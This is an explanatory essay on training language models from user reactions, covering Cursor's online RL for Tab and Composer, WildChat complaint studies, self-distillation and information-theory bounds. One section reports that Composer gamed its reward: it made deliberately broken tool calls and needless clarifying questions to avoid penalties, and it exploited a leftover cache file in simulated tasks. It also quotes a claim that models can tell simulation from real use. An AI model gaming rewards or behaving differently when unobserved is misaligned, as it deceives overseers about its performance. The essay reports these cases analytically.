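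In a company post from September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Suppose a model receives a reward of 0.75 when a programmer accepts its suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. Showing a suggestion then has a positive expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance averages −0.15, so the model should show nothing. More generally, if the reward for acceptance is a and the penalty for rejection is b, the threshold is b /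 (a + b). If a and b are equal, the model should show only suggestions that programmers accept more than half the time. Choosing a and b therefore means deciding how many rejected suggestions are acceptable for each accepted one.

The model doesn't need to be given p. Training makes it less likely to show the kinds of suggestions that programmers usually reject, and more likely to show nothing instead. Cursor chose to change the Tab model itself so that it would produce fewer bad suggestions, rather than train a second model to predict acceptance and hide weak ones. GitHub Copilot, a competing product, used such a filter in 2022 and hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and on whether the model can jump to another place in the code and suggest more.

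The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main gain was fewer bad suggestions to ignore. The result is valuable, but it doesn't show that the model could write code its predecessor couldn't.

Acceptance also depends on the person. Cursor describes a study in which junior developers were more likely than senior ones to accept code from Tab, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from agents, which carry out whole tasks. So the same suggestion might get a reward of 0.75 from one programmer and −0.25 from another. Averaging over many users reduces the noise, but the model still learns the standards of the people who use the product most.

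### Why Cursor keeps replacing the model

The policy gradient formula requires on-policy data, meaning data generated by the current model. Suggestions collected before an update came from a slightly different model. This difference has little effect while it is small, but it grows with each update.

Meta's reward model can score new responses without involving users. Cursor needs real programmers to react to its model's responses, so it has to release each new version before it can collect more on-policy data. For Tab, releasing a version and gathering the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours.

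Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, its coding agent. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) contrasts completion tools, which suggest individual lines under close supervision, with agents that can add a feature across dozens of files. A programmer can judge one of Tab's suggestions at a glance, but may need to run an agent's code, or use it for a while, to tell whether it is good.

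Composer does most of its learning before these users try it. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company took Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks. Training on live users supplements this because a company can simulate a programmer's computer much more accurately than it can simulate the programmer.

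### Composer's five-hour cycle

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 Cursor post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, and calculates how to adjust the model's weights. It then checks the new version for lost abilities with tests that include CursorBench, a collection of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If the new version passes, Cursor releases it to users and the cycle begins again.

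The post doesn't give the full reward formula, but Cursor has explained how it measures user satisfaction. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes a "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's changes that remain in the user's code after a fixed time. A language model also reads the user's replies. The agent probably did its job if the user moves on to the next feature, and probably didn't if the user pastes in an error message.

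These reactions are noisy, so Cursor needs large batches of them to improve Composer. Jackson and colleagues argue that stale data would add to the problem, because training could keep strengthening a behaviour after it stopped being useful. For example, if Composer improved at first by asking fewer questions, training on old sessions would keep pushing it in that direction even once it was asking too few. Sessions with the latest version can show that the change has gone far enough.

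In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. The post doesn't give the starting rates, the number of users or any error margins, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. The first two measures are close to what the training seems to have rewarded. They show that the training changed how users reacted, but not whether the code they kept was correct.

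### Two ways Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer calls tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, presumably because the call looked like a technical fault. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward for an ordinary failure.

Training encouraged broken calls even though a discarded example can't directly make a behaviour more likely. A plausible explanation is that training kept making ordinary failed attempts less likely, so some other behaviour had to become more likely. On easy tasks that could be successful attempts, but on hard tasks there were few successes, and broken calls were one of the few behaviours that training never penalised. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

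In the second exploit, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so asking a question let it avoid a bad reward. Asking is sometimes right, since requests can be ambiguous. But nothing in the reward stopped Composer from asking more and more often, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't intervened.

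Cursor deliberately used the same arithmetic for Tab. Doing nothing earns zero, so the model should act only when the expected reward for acting is above zero. Doing nothing does little harm in Tab, because the programmer carries on typing, but someone who asks Composer to fix a bug still has the bug after a needless question. Cursor's monitoring showed the edit rate falling, and the company changed the reward until the rate stabilised, though the post doesn't describe the exact change.

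### Do real users expose cheating sooner?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users creates more opportunities for reward hacking, because a model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects data or calculates rewards. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where it just earns the model a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will react if it doesn't work, so each attempted hack essentially alerts the company to a flaw.

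Simulations contain shortcuts that real work lacks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes training tasks in which an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file. A user who wants a new feature has no deleted copy for the model to find. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano said that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and then tries tricks that earn more reward in the simulation. Training on real sessions removes that difference.

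Yet Composer's two exploits don't support the claim very well. A failed tool call or a pointless question would probably have annoyed users, but their annoyance had little effect on training because Cursor was discarding the examples with broken calls and its reward didn't penalise the questions. Cursor's monitoring caught the questions, and the post doesn't say how the company discovered the broken calls.

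Cursor also caught cheating in simulations, where monitoring tools helped it find the Composer 2.5 shortcuts. During Composer 2's simulated training, it noticed the model writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal when it had other tools, and added rewards to correct such habits. In both settings, Cursor relied on checking the model's behavior as well as its score.

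Meta's live test is a clearer counterexample. Users gave the most hearts to the model that said "bye" most often, so it would have looked like the best one to release if hearts were the only measure. The researchers noticed the problem by reading conversations. Some users may well have disliked the repeated farewells, but a missing heart doesn't show whether someone was annoyed or just didn't react.

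The argument from Jackson and colleagues also requires that the reward "truly captures what users want", but users can react only to what they notice. A programmer may keep an edit with a hidden security flaw for months, and it will count as a success. Cursor gives no figures for how quickly it detected cheating in either setting. Its claim is most convincing for failures that users notice right away, provided the company records their reactions and counts them against the model.

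Users may also take longer to react as agents improve. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours at a time. They think feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because people will be judging finished work. It will also be harder to tell which of the agent's many decisions led to the reaction.

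## How can a model learn from what users say next?

A click or a kept edit doesn't show why the user reacted that way, but users often explain themselves in their next message. Suppose someone tells a chatbot to answer yes or no to whether water is wet, and it replies "YES, water is wet." A thumbs-down would show only that the user disliked the answer, perhaps because they think water isn't wet or because they wanted an explanation. The message "I said YES or NO only" shows that the problem was the extra words and that the chatbot should have stopped after "YES."

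If the thumbs-down became a negative reward in GRPO, training would lower the probability of every token in the answer, including the "YES" that the user had asked for. The written complaint contains enough information to discourage only what came after "YES", but it is difficult to turn a sentence into a change in the model's weights.

### What users write in WildChat

Companies keep most of their chat logs private, so much of the research on follow-up messages relies on WildChat, a public collection of just over a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to users who agreed to have their chats published. These users probably weren't typical. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that the chatbots were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine learning models, which tends to attract technically minded visitors.

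Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a paper mostly from Meta, had GPT-4o sort WildChat's user messages into five kinds:

| Kind of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Renewed attempt with feedback | 26.51% |
| Renewed attempt without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

Messages in which users tried again with feedback were about 21 times as common as praise, probably because satisfied users often just leave. These messages averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for first requests, and made up 83% of what users wrote after the fifth turn.

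These shares depend heavily on what counts as feedback. One user asked what wearing a hood meant in a fictional world, then asked how its different social classes saw the practice. Jin and colleagues give this as an example of a renewed attempt with feedback, but the user may just have been curious. Their figures imply that 36% of messages after the first request contain feedback. *WildReward* (2026), which examined 10,000 exchanges from the same collection, found negative feedback in only 17% and classed 82% as neutral.

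Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand for *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* and found much more feedback, in about nine out of ten follow-ups. When they tested GPT-4o-mini on these conversations and a similar set from another source, it found only about a third of the feedback. The 26.5% figure is therefore a rough estimate, but even by the lowest of these counts, written complaints are far more common than the hearts on Meta AI.

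### Rewriting the answer the user complained about

Jin and colleagues call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). It has two versions, and they tested both on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

The first version uses complaints to produce better answers. In one WildChat conversation, a user asked for 20 themes for a children's summer camp, then for 20 more, adding "make them creative". The model receives the original request, its answer and this follow-up, and revises the answer. The two answers then form a training pair for DPO, with the revision marked as better. The training prompt leaves out the complaint, so the model is trained to produce the more creative list from the original request alone.

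It does include a short summary of the user, which the researchers call a persona. To write it, a language model reads the user's past messages and lists up to five things they prefer in answers, such as statistics or plain language.

The second version works even if the user never complained about the answer. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and an existing reward model scores them using the user's persona. For someone who often asks for evidence, an answer with figures should score higher than one without. DPO then trains the model on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Past complaints affect this version only through the persona.

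The researchers tested the trained model on the held-out last five conversations of each of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model judged whether each user would prefer the trained model's answer or ChatGPT's original one. The researchers also used AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test in which a language model compares answers, with a correction for their length.

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's original | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
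|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites made without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites guided by the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Rewards that ignore the user | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Rewards based on the persona | 51.3% | 77.9% |

In the second row, the key comparison for rewrites, the model answered the same requests again without seeing its earlier answers or the complaints. Training on these new answers gained 13.8 points. Seeing the complaints added 5.7 points on the test with real users' conversations but only half a point on AlpacaEval, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the complaints. The persona added 3.4 points to the reward-based version on the real-user test and 0.9 on AlpacaEval. Ten human judges preferred both versions of RLHI to the untrained model more than 70% of the time, but that comparison doesn't isolate the value of the complaints.

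The rewrites also needed heavy filtering. The researchers discarded any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original, along with pairs that showed other signs of a poor prompt. Without these filters, the gain on the users' conversations fell from more than 20 points to 2.5. A reward model trained on other people's preferences therefore strongly influenced which complaints the model learned from.

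Some of the noise may come from how the researchers built the data. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, they kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama, so a user's complaint may describe a fault in ChatGPT's answer that Llama's doesn't have.

### The reasoning result and its simulated users

Jin and colleagues also report that training on complaint-guided rewrites raised average accuracy from 26.5% to 31.8% on four tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. The researchers took 10,000 faulty solutions from PRM800K, a public dataset in which people had marked each step of a solution as right or wrong. A simulated user, rather than a real one, then pointed to the first bad step with a message such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". The model revised the solution, and the researchers trained the model on both versions with DPO, as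 before.

The simulated user never supplied the right answer, so the experiment suggests that a model can learn from being told where it went wrong. But the user's messages were accurate because annotators had already checked every step, and someone who asks a chatbot for help with a problem often can't check the steps themselves. The paper also gives no result on these tests for rewrites made without the user's message, so it's unclear how much of the 5.3-point gain came from telling the model which step was wrong.

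### Rescoring the answer in hindsight

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses self-distillation, without the rewrite, the persona or the reward model. In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each token. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra information in its prompt, which in this method is the user's next message.

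The model first answers as usual. Once the user has replied, the software adds the reply to the original request, with a note that this is a future message and should guide the answer. It then runs the model over the answer it has already written, and records how probable each token would have been with the reply in view. The learning signal for token i is

A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

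Here x is the conversation up to the request, y_i is the token, y_<i is the tokens before it, and o is the user's follow-up. A_i is positive if the follow-up makes the token more probable and negative if it makes it less probable. A_i replaces the advantage in the policy gradient formula, and each token now has its own.

In the example about water, the probabilities might look like this (the numbers are invented):

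| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | A_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| , | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.08 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Training pushes the comma's probability down by far the most, because the answer should have stopped there. It pushes "water" down much less, because something has to follow a comma and the complaint does little to change what that is. As the comma becomes less probable, the other options after "YES" become more probable, including ending the answer there. The next time someone asks for a yes or no, the model should be more likely to give just that, even without a complaint in its prompt.

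Follow-ups about style work the same way. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Just" got strongly negative values. When the user changed the subject, for example by asking for 27 × 4 after getting an email, the values were close to zero throughout the email. So the method doesn't need a separate step to pick out the messages that contain feedback.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions, the signal for a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward for it, minus a correction term. One assumption, that the model treats the follow-up as evidence and updates by Bayes' rule, fits complaints poorly. "I said YES or NO only" is most likely to follow a wordy answer, so strict use of Bayes' rule would make a wordy answer more probable after the complaint. In practice, the signal correctly discourages such answers because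 the model interprets the complaint as an instruction.

### Results from 14,000 conversations

The researchers trained four open models on WildFeedback, a selection of about 3% of WildChat's conversations that contain signs of feedback. After removing conversations with no follow-up, they had 14,000 left, which gave about 50,000 combinations of request, answer and reply. They tested the models on AlpacaEval, on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, and on hard mathematics and coding questions from ArenaHard.

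| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B, after imitation only | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Most of the gains are small, and the paper gives no error margins for them. Qwen3-4B had the largest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but was the only model to get worse on hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suspect that smaller models are less able to use a follow-up. When trained on a random sample of WildChat that wasn't selected for feedback, Qwen3-8B still improved slightly on AlpacaEval and IFEval but fell from 14.0 to 13.4 on hard prompts.

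The answers in these logs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the models were rescoring other models' answers rather than their own. The gains don't seem to come from copying those answers, because Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9 when the researchers trained it only to imitate them. They didn't try pairing answers with follow-ups from unrelated conversations, which would have shown more directly how much the users' words mattered.

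A similar check on mathematics problems gives some reason for caution. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which the teacher sees a worked solution. Giving the teacher the solution to a different problem, or no solution, generally worked about as well. They also tested self-distillation on programming problems, with a teacher that saw a successful attempt and any error messages. This improved Qwen3-8B by 23 points on the problems it trained on but made it 2.5 points worse on new ones, while GRPO made it 3.7 points better on new ones.

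These experiments didn't involve user conversations, and Kleine Buening and colleagues tested their models on benchmarks rather than on the training conversations. But the results on hard prompts may have a related cause. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) finds that self-distillation can suppress expressions of uncertainty. A teacher with extra information has less to be uncertain about, and the student may learn to answer just as confidently without that information. Nobody has shown that this explains Qwen3-4B's decline.

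### Using the verdict as well as the advice

A reply such as "you should have checked the file first" shows both that the model did badly and what it should have done, while "Thanks, looks good" contains only a verdict. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train on both verdicts and corrections. A judge model turns each reply into a score of 1, 0 or −1 and writes a short hint if the reply contains a usable correction. They use the score in GRPO and give the hint to a self-distillation teacher.

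They tested this with simulated users who had fixed preferences, such as a teacher who wanted friendly comments on homework. Training on hints alone took an average of 29.7 sessions before the model reliably met a user's preferences from the first message. Training on scores alone took 14.1 sessions, and training on both took 10.3. A hint contains more information than a score, but many replies don't yield a hint, whereas every reply can get a score. The preferences were simple enough to check by counting words or looking for phrases such as "well done", so the ranking might be different for harder kinds of correction.

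### When the user's words made the model worse

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint is useful beyond the fact that someone complained. They collected answers that had drawn negative feedback in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-4o-mini then wrote two sets of new answers to the same requests, one from scratch and one using the old answer and the complaint. The researchers trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate one set or the other.

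They tested these models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which come from real users and are over five times as long on average. GPT-4 scored the answers. For the models trained on WildChat requests, the scores were:

| Model and test | Answers from scratch | Answers using the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
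| Mistral, MT-Bench | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna, WildBench | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildBench | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The complaints raised scores on the short questions but lowered them on the long ones. With LMSYS requests, they raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score slightly, made no difference to Mistral's, and lowered both models' WildBench scores. Vicuna's WildBench score of 23.4 is even below the 26.0 it had before any of this training.

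Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's questions already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to infer unstated wishes may follow the actual instructions less closely. Their other measurements fit this explanation, because the complaint-based answers often addressed a request that the user hadn't made yet. A reward model given only the original WildChat request scored the complaint-based answer higher than the fresh one just 9% of the time, compared with 44% when it was also given the complaint.

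### Is the judge missing the improvement?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation is partly at fault. They had two models revise answers with and without the user's feedback, and checked whether each revision fixed the problem. On 1,000 examples from real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26% to 53% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. But when a stronger Gemini model compared the two revisions, it more often chose the one written without feedback.

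The researchers then looked only at cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other didn't. The judge picked the right one in 34% of these cases for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 54% for Qwen3-8B's. It seems to have favoured general polish over the one correction the user needed.

On the real conversations, though, another language model decided whether a problem was fixed, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check. The evidence is better for a second set of examples, in which the researchers inserted the errors themselves. In one type, they removed the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for Gemini and from 43% to 78% for Qwen3-8B, and here the automatic check agreed well with human judgments. When only Gemini's revision with feedback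 had worked, the judge still chose the faulty revision or called a tie in 45% of cases.

The content of feedback helps a model correct its current answer. That doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' result, which concerned how a model performs on new questions after training on such corrections. An unreliable judge may explain part of the drop on WildBench, but nobody has rescored those answers to check.

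Don-Yehiya and colleagues also removed feedback specific to one user, which Liu and colleagues had kept. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the correction is right for that person but a bad default for everyone who wants pasta. An automatic filter classified only 48% of the real feedback as applicable to all users with the same question.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction within a single message. In its example, a user corrects a fact, points out a length limit, asks for a kitchen analogy and requests an unrelated poem. Any good answer needed the right facts and length, so the model learns these as default behaviour. The analogy is optional, so a separate add-on to the model learns when such a refinement would suit the task. The poem is a new request and gives no information about the earlier answer.

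### Silent users and uncomprehending models

All of these methods learn mainly from faults that users notice and mention. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat and found some kind of failure in 63% of them. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of those failures, and the user's behaviour made the failure clearly visible in only 12%. Many users left after one answer, but half the failures were invisible even in conversations with more than one request. Sometimes the chatbot was confidently wrong and the user believed it.

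Training can even reinforce a bad answer if the user doesn't object to it. Kleine Buening and colleagues noticed that when a user changed the subject, the previous answer sometimes received slightly positive values, as though the user had been content with it. If a model wrongly says that 350 degrees Fahrenheit is 190 Celsius, and the user believes it and moves on to ask about icing, training may therefore make the error a little more likely.

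Simulated users don't have this problem. In another experiment by Kleine Buening and colleagues, Qwen3-4B learned to write for a simulated user that preferred short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's over 85% of the time. But the simulated user commented on every answer and always had clear preferences.

Users who give feedback may be wrong, or may want something the model shouldn't provide. *WildReward* found that some users complained about correct refusals. Liu and colleagues found that much of the praise in LMSYS was for answers where users had got the model to ignore its safety rules. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish a well-meant correction from an attempt to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

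The model also has to be able to interpret the complaint and act on it. Liu and colleagues compared answers from LMSYS, mostly by the older model Vicuna-13B, with the same models' next attempts after a complaint. A reward model scored the new attempt higher only 58% of the time. *Feedback Friction* (2025) describes tests in which stronger models repeatedly got feedback from another model that had the correct answers. They improved but levelled off below the accuracy they should have reached, mostly because they failed to use good feedback.

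This matters most for self-distillation, where the teacher is the model itself. If a user writes "that's wrong" about the oven temperature, the model may shift probability from 190 to 177 if it has learned the conversion formula. Otherwise, it can learn to avoid 190, but the complaint doesn't favor 177 over any other number.

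## How much can a reaction teach?

The complaint "I said YES or NO only" contains more information than a thumbs-down. Information theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, can measure how much more. It measures only quantity, so a bit about punctuation counts as much as a bit about whether a medicine is safe.

### Counting the bits in a click

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Unlikely outcomes carry more because they are more surprising. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so one with a 1-in-8 chance carries 3 bits. The average over both outcomes is the signal's entropy, which is the most information it can carry:

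H(p) = p · log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1/(1 − p))

H(p) reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. If a reaction comes once in a thousand messages, about the rate of hearts on Meta AI, H(p) is only about 0.011 bits per message. Each reaction carries nearly 10 bits, but each silence carries only about 0.0014 bits because it was almost certain. A million messages therefore carry at most about 11,000 bits, or 1.4 kilobytes, which is about 1,400 characters of plain text.

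A company can increase the information per example by discarding most of the examples without a reaction. If one in ten of the remaining examples has a reaction, each example carries up to 0.47 bits. But this only shrinks the dataset and adds nothing to what users revealed.

Reactions also carry less information than their entropy about what the company wants to know if they don't reliably reflect it. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are right, and users' thumbs match the truth 80% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. Each thumb then has an entropy of 1 bit but provides only 1 − H(0.8), or about 0.28 bits, of information about whether the answer was right.

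### What a sentence or a correct answer adds

The WildChat messages in which users asked for another attempt and gave feedback averaged 272 characters. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports that English text averages about 3.7 bits per token when measured with a language model, which is roughly 1 bit per character. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, estimated less than half a bit per character for text with a very long context. At these rates, a follow-up of average length carries about 130 to 270 bits, and the 21 characters of "I said YES or NO only" carry about 10 to 20.

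Most of those bits reflect the user's choice of words. "Make it shorter" and "too long, please cut" give the same instruction, and a model gains little from knowing which one a user typed. The useful part of a message can still carry much more information than a click. If a complaint identifies one fault out of 64 equally likely ones, it provides 6 bits. Conveying that much would take at least six yes-or-no reactions.

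A supervised example, which shows the model a correct answer, also provides more information than a right-or-wrong verdict when the model is usually wrong. In the oven example, the starting model gave the correct answer of 177 with probability 0.05. Showing the model that answer provides log₂(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits. A verdict on one of the model's own attempts provides only 0.29 bits on average, because the verdict is nearly always "wrong".

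| Chance that the model's attempt is correct | Bits from seeing the correct answer | Average bits from a verdict on one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 20 | 4.3 | 0.29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 0.00002 |

As questions get harder, a model can learn more from seeing a correct answer and less from a verdict on its own. Longer examples contain even more information. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 post by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that typical training text contains around 1 bit per token. At that rate, a 500-token worked solution could contain about 500 bits, although many of them would be about wording.

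### The data-processing inequality

These figures limit what any training method can learn about users. The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits that knowing B provides about A, on average. Let U stand for what users want, θ0 for the starting model's weights, F for the feedback together with the conversations it came from, and θ for the weights after training. The training software calculates θ from θ0 and F, plus some random numbers that have nothing to do with users' wishes. The data-processing inequality then gives

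I(U; θ) ≤ I(U; θ0, F)

In words, training can't give the weights more information about users' wishes than the feedback and the starting model already contain. If the company also uses annotators or written rules, the information from them belongs on the right-hand side too. The starting model may contribute a large share, because pretraining text includes many people explaining what they want.

The inequality also applies to reward models. Meta's P[Love] can score a billion new responses, but those scores together contain no more information about Meta's users than the logged conversations, the hearts and the model that P[Love] started from.

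This limit applies to hidden facts, not to what a model can work out from facts it already has. A model can't calculate whether a particular user wants oven temperatures rounded to the nearest ten, so that information has to come from outside the model. But a model that knows the conversion formula can calculate the answer 177 without any reaction from the user. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) points out that Shannon's theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who already knows every consequence of a known rule. By that standard, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, even though it reached superhuman strength from the rules of its games and no human examples.

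### One bit per attempt

Schulman and colleagues used a similar argument to estimate how much a policy gradient can learn from one episode, meaning one complete attempt and its reward. The update from an episode is the advantage multiplied by ∇ log π(y|x), which the software can calculate from the response and the current weights before anyone has scored anything. Only the advantage depends on the hidden reward function R, so if G is the update,

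I(G; R | history) ≤ H(advantage)

The limit is 1 bit if the advantage can take two equally likely values, and 5 bits if it can take 32. If every attempt earns the same reward, the limit is zero. The length of the response and the size of the model don't affect the limit.

If this argument is right, reinforcement learning shouldn't need to change many numbers. To test this, Thinking Machines used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the smallest standard adapter has one column and one row, so LoRA trains 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Across Llama 3.1 8B, that comes to about 3 million trainable numbers. The researchers trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which provided at most 320,000 bits. The smallest adapter did as well as training all 8 billion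 weights. In supervised learning on larger datasets, small adapters fell behind, apparently because they had too little capacity for the data.

That result fits the argument but doesn't test the limit closely, because the adapter had several times more capacity than it needed. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tests it much more closely, with an adapter that has only 13 trainable numbers, or 208 bits. These numbers adjust fixed patterns derived from the model's own weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training the adapter with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%. The run produced about 90,000 rewards, so the adapter could hold at most 1% of the bits they could have carried.

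Some of that gain may be superficial. In another table in the same paper, the untrained model scores 88% on GSM8K, so the 76% may partly reflect how the researchers asked the questions or read the answers. In a more convincing run on harder problems, training 13 numbers raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all the weights raised it to 55.2%. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trainable numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mostly changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions.

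### Why so few bits can achieve so much

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model receives with how many tokens it must process to get it. For most of pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits of information. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single verdict, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses a million tokens per attempt. By these figures, pretraining provides between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token as reinforcement learning.

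Hearts would provide even less information per token. At 0.011 bits for a chat reply of 300 tokens, they provide about 0.00004 bits per token. But the company had to generate those replies for its users anyway, so the information costs it little extra.

Ord also points out that a verdict provides a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 99%, it provides 0.08 bits, so turning a fairly reliable model into a very reliable one takes many verdicts.

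Yet reinforcement learning clearly works, sometimes within a few dozen updates, probably because the few bits it provides are all about whether the model did the task correctly. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting every token, including the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, and most of that information has no bearing on whether the model can solve an equation. Morris and colleagues offer a similar explanation for one of their comparisons, in which imitating written solutions raised the GSM8K score only to 83% with the same 13 trainable numbers. Imitation doesn't distinguish the features of a solution that matter from those that don't, so the model has to use its limited capacity on all of them. With rewards, the features that matter keep coinciding with success, while the others average out.

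A few bits can also have a large effect by selecting something that already exists. Twenty bits are enough to pick one book from a library of a million, even though the book contains millions of bits. A capable starting model is like that library, because it can already produce better answers and the reward only has to select a way of answering. 11,000 bits would be far too few for the model to learn English from its rewards.

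This explanation works better for verifiers than for users. A unit test measures roughly what the programmer cares about, though an attempt can fail over something trivial, such as a badly formatted answer. A heart reaction may reflect the user's mood or the end of a pleasant chat, so much of the little information it carries is about something other than the quality of the response.

Ord accepts that the value of information depends on what it is about, and that the bit counts are only upper limits. He guesses that the shortage of information limits how broadly models learn. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became far better than any human at particular games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord therefore expects models that rely more on reinforcement learning to improve greatly on the tasks their developers chose, with fewer unexpected gains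 elsewhere. The bit counts alone don't establish this, because a small change to a general habit, such as checking one's work, could help with many tasks.

### Which part of the answer earned the reward?

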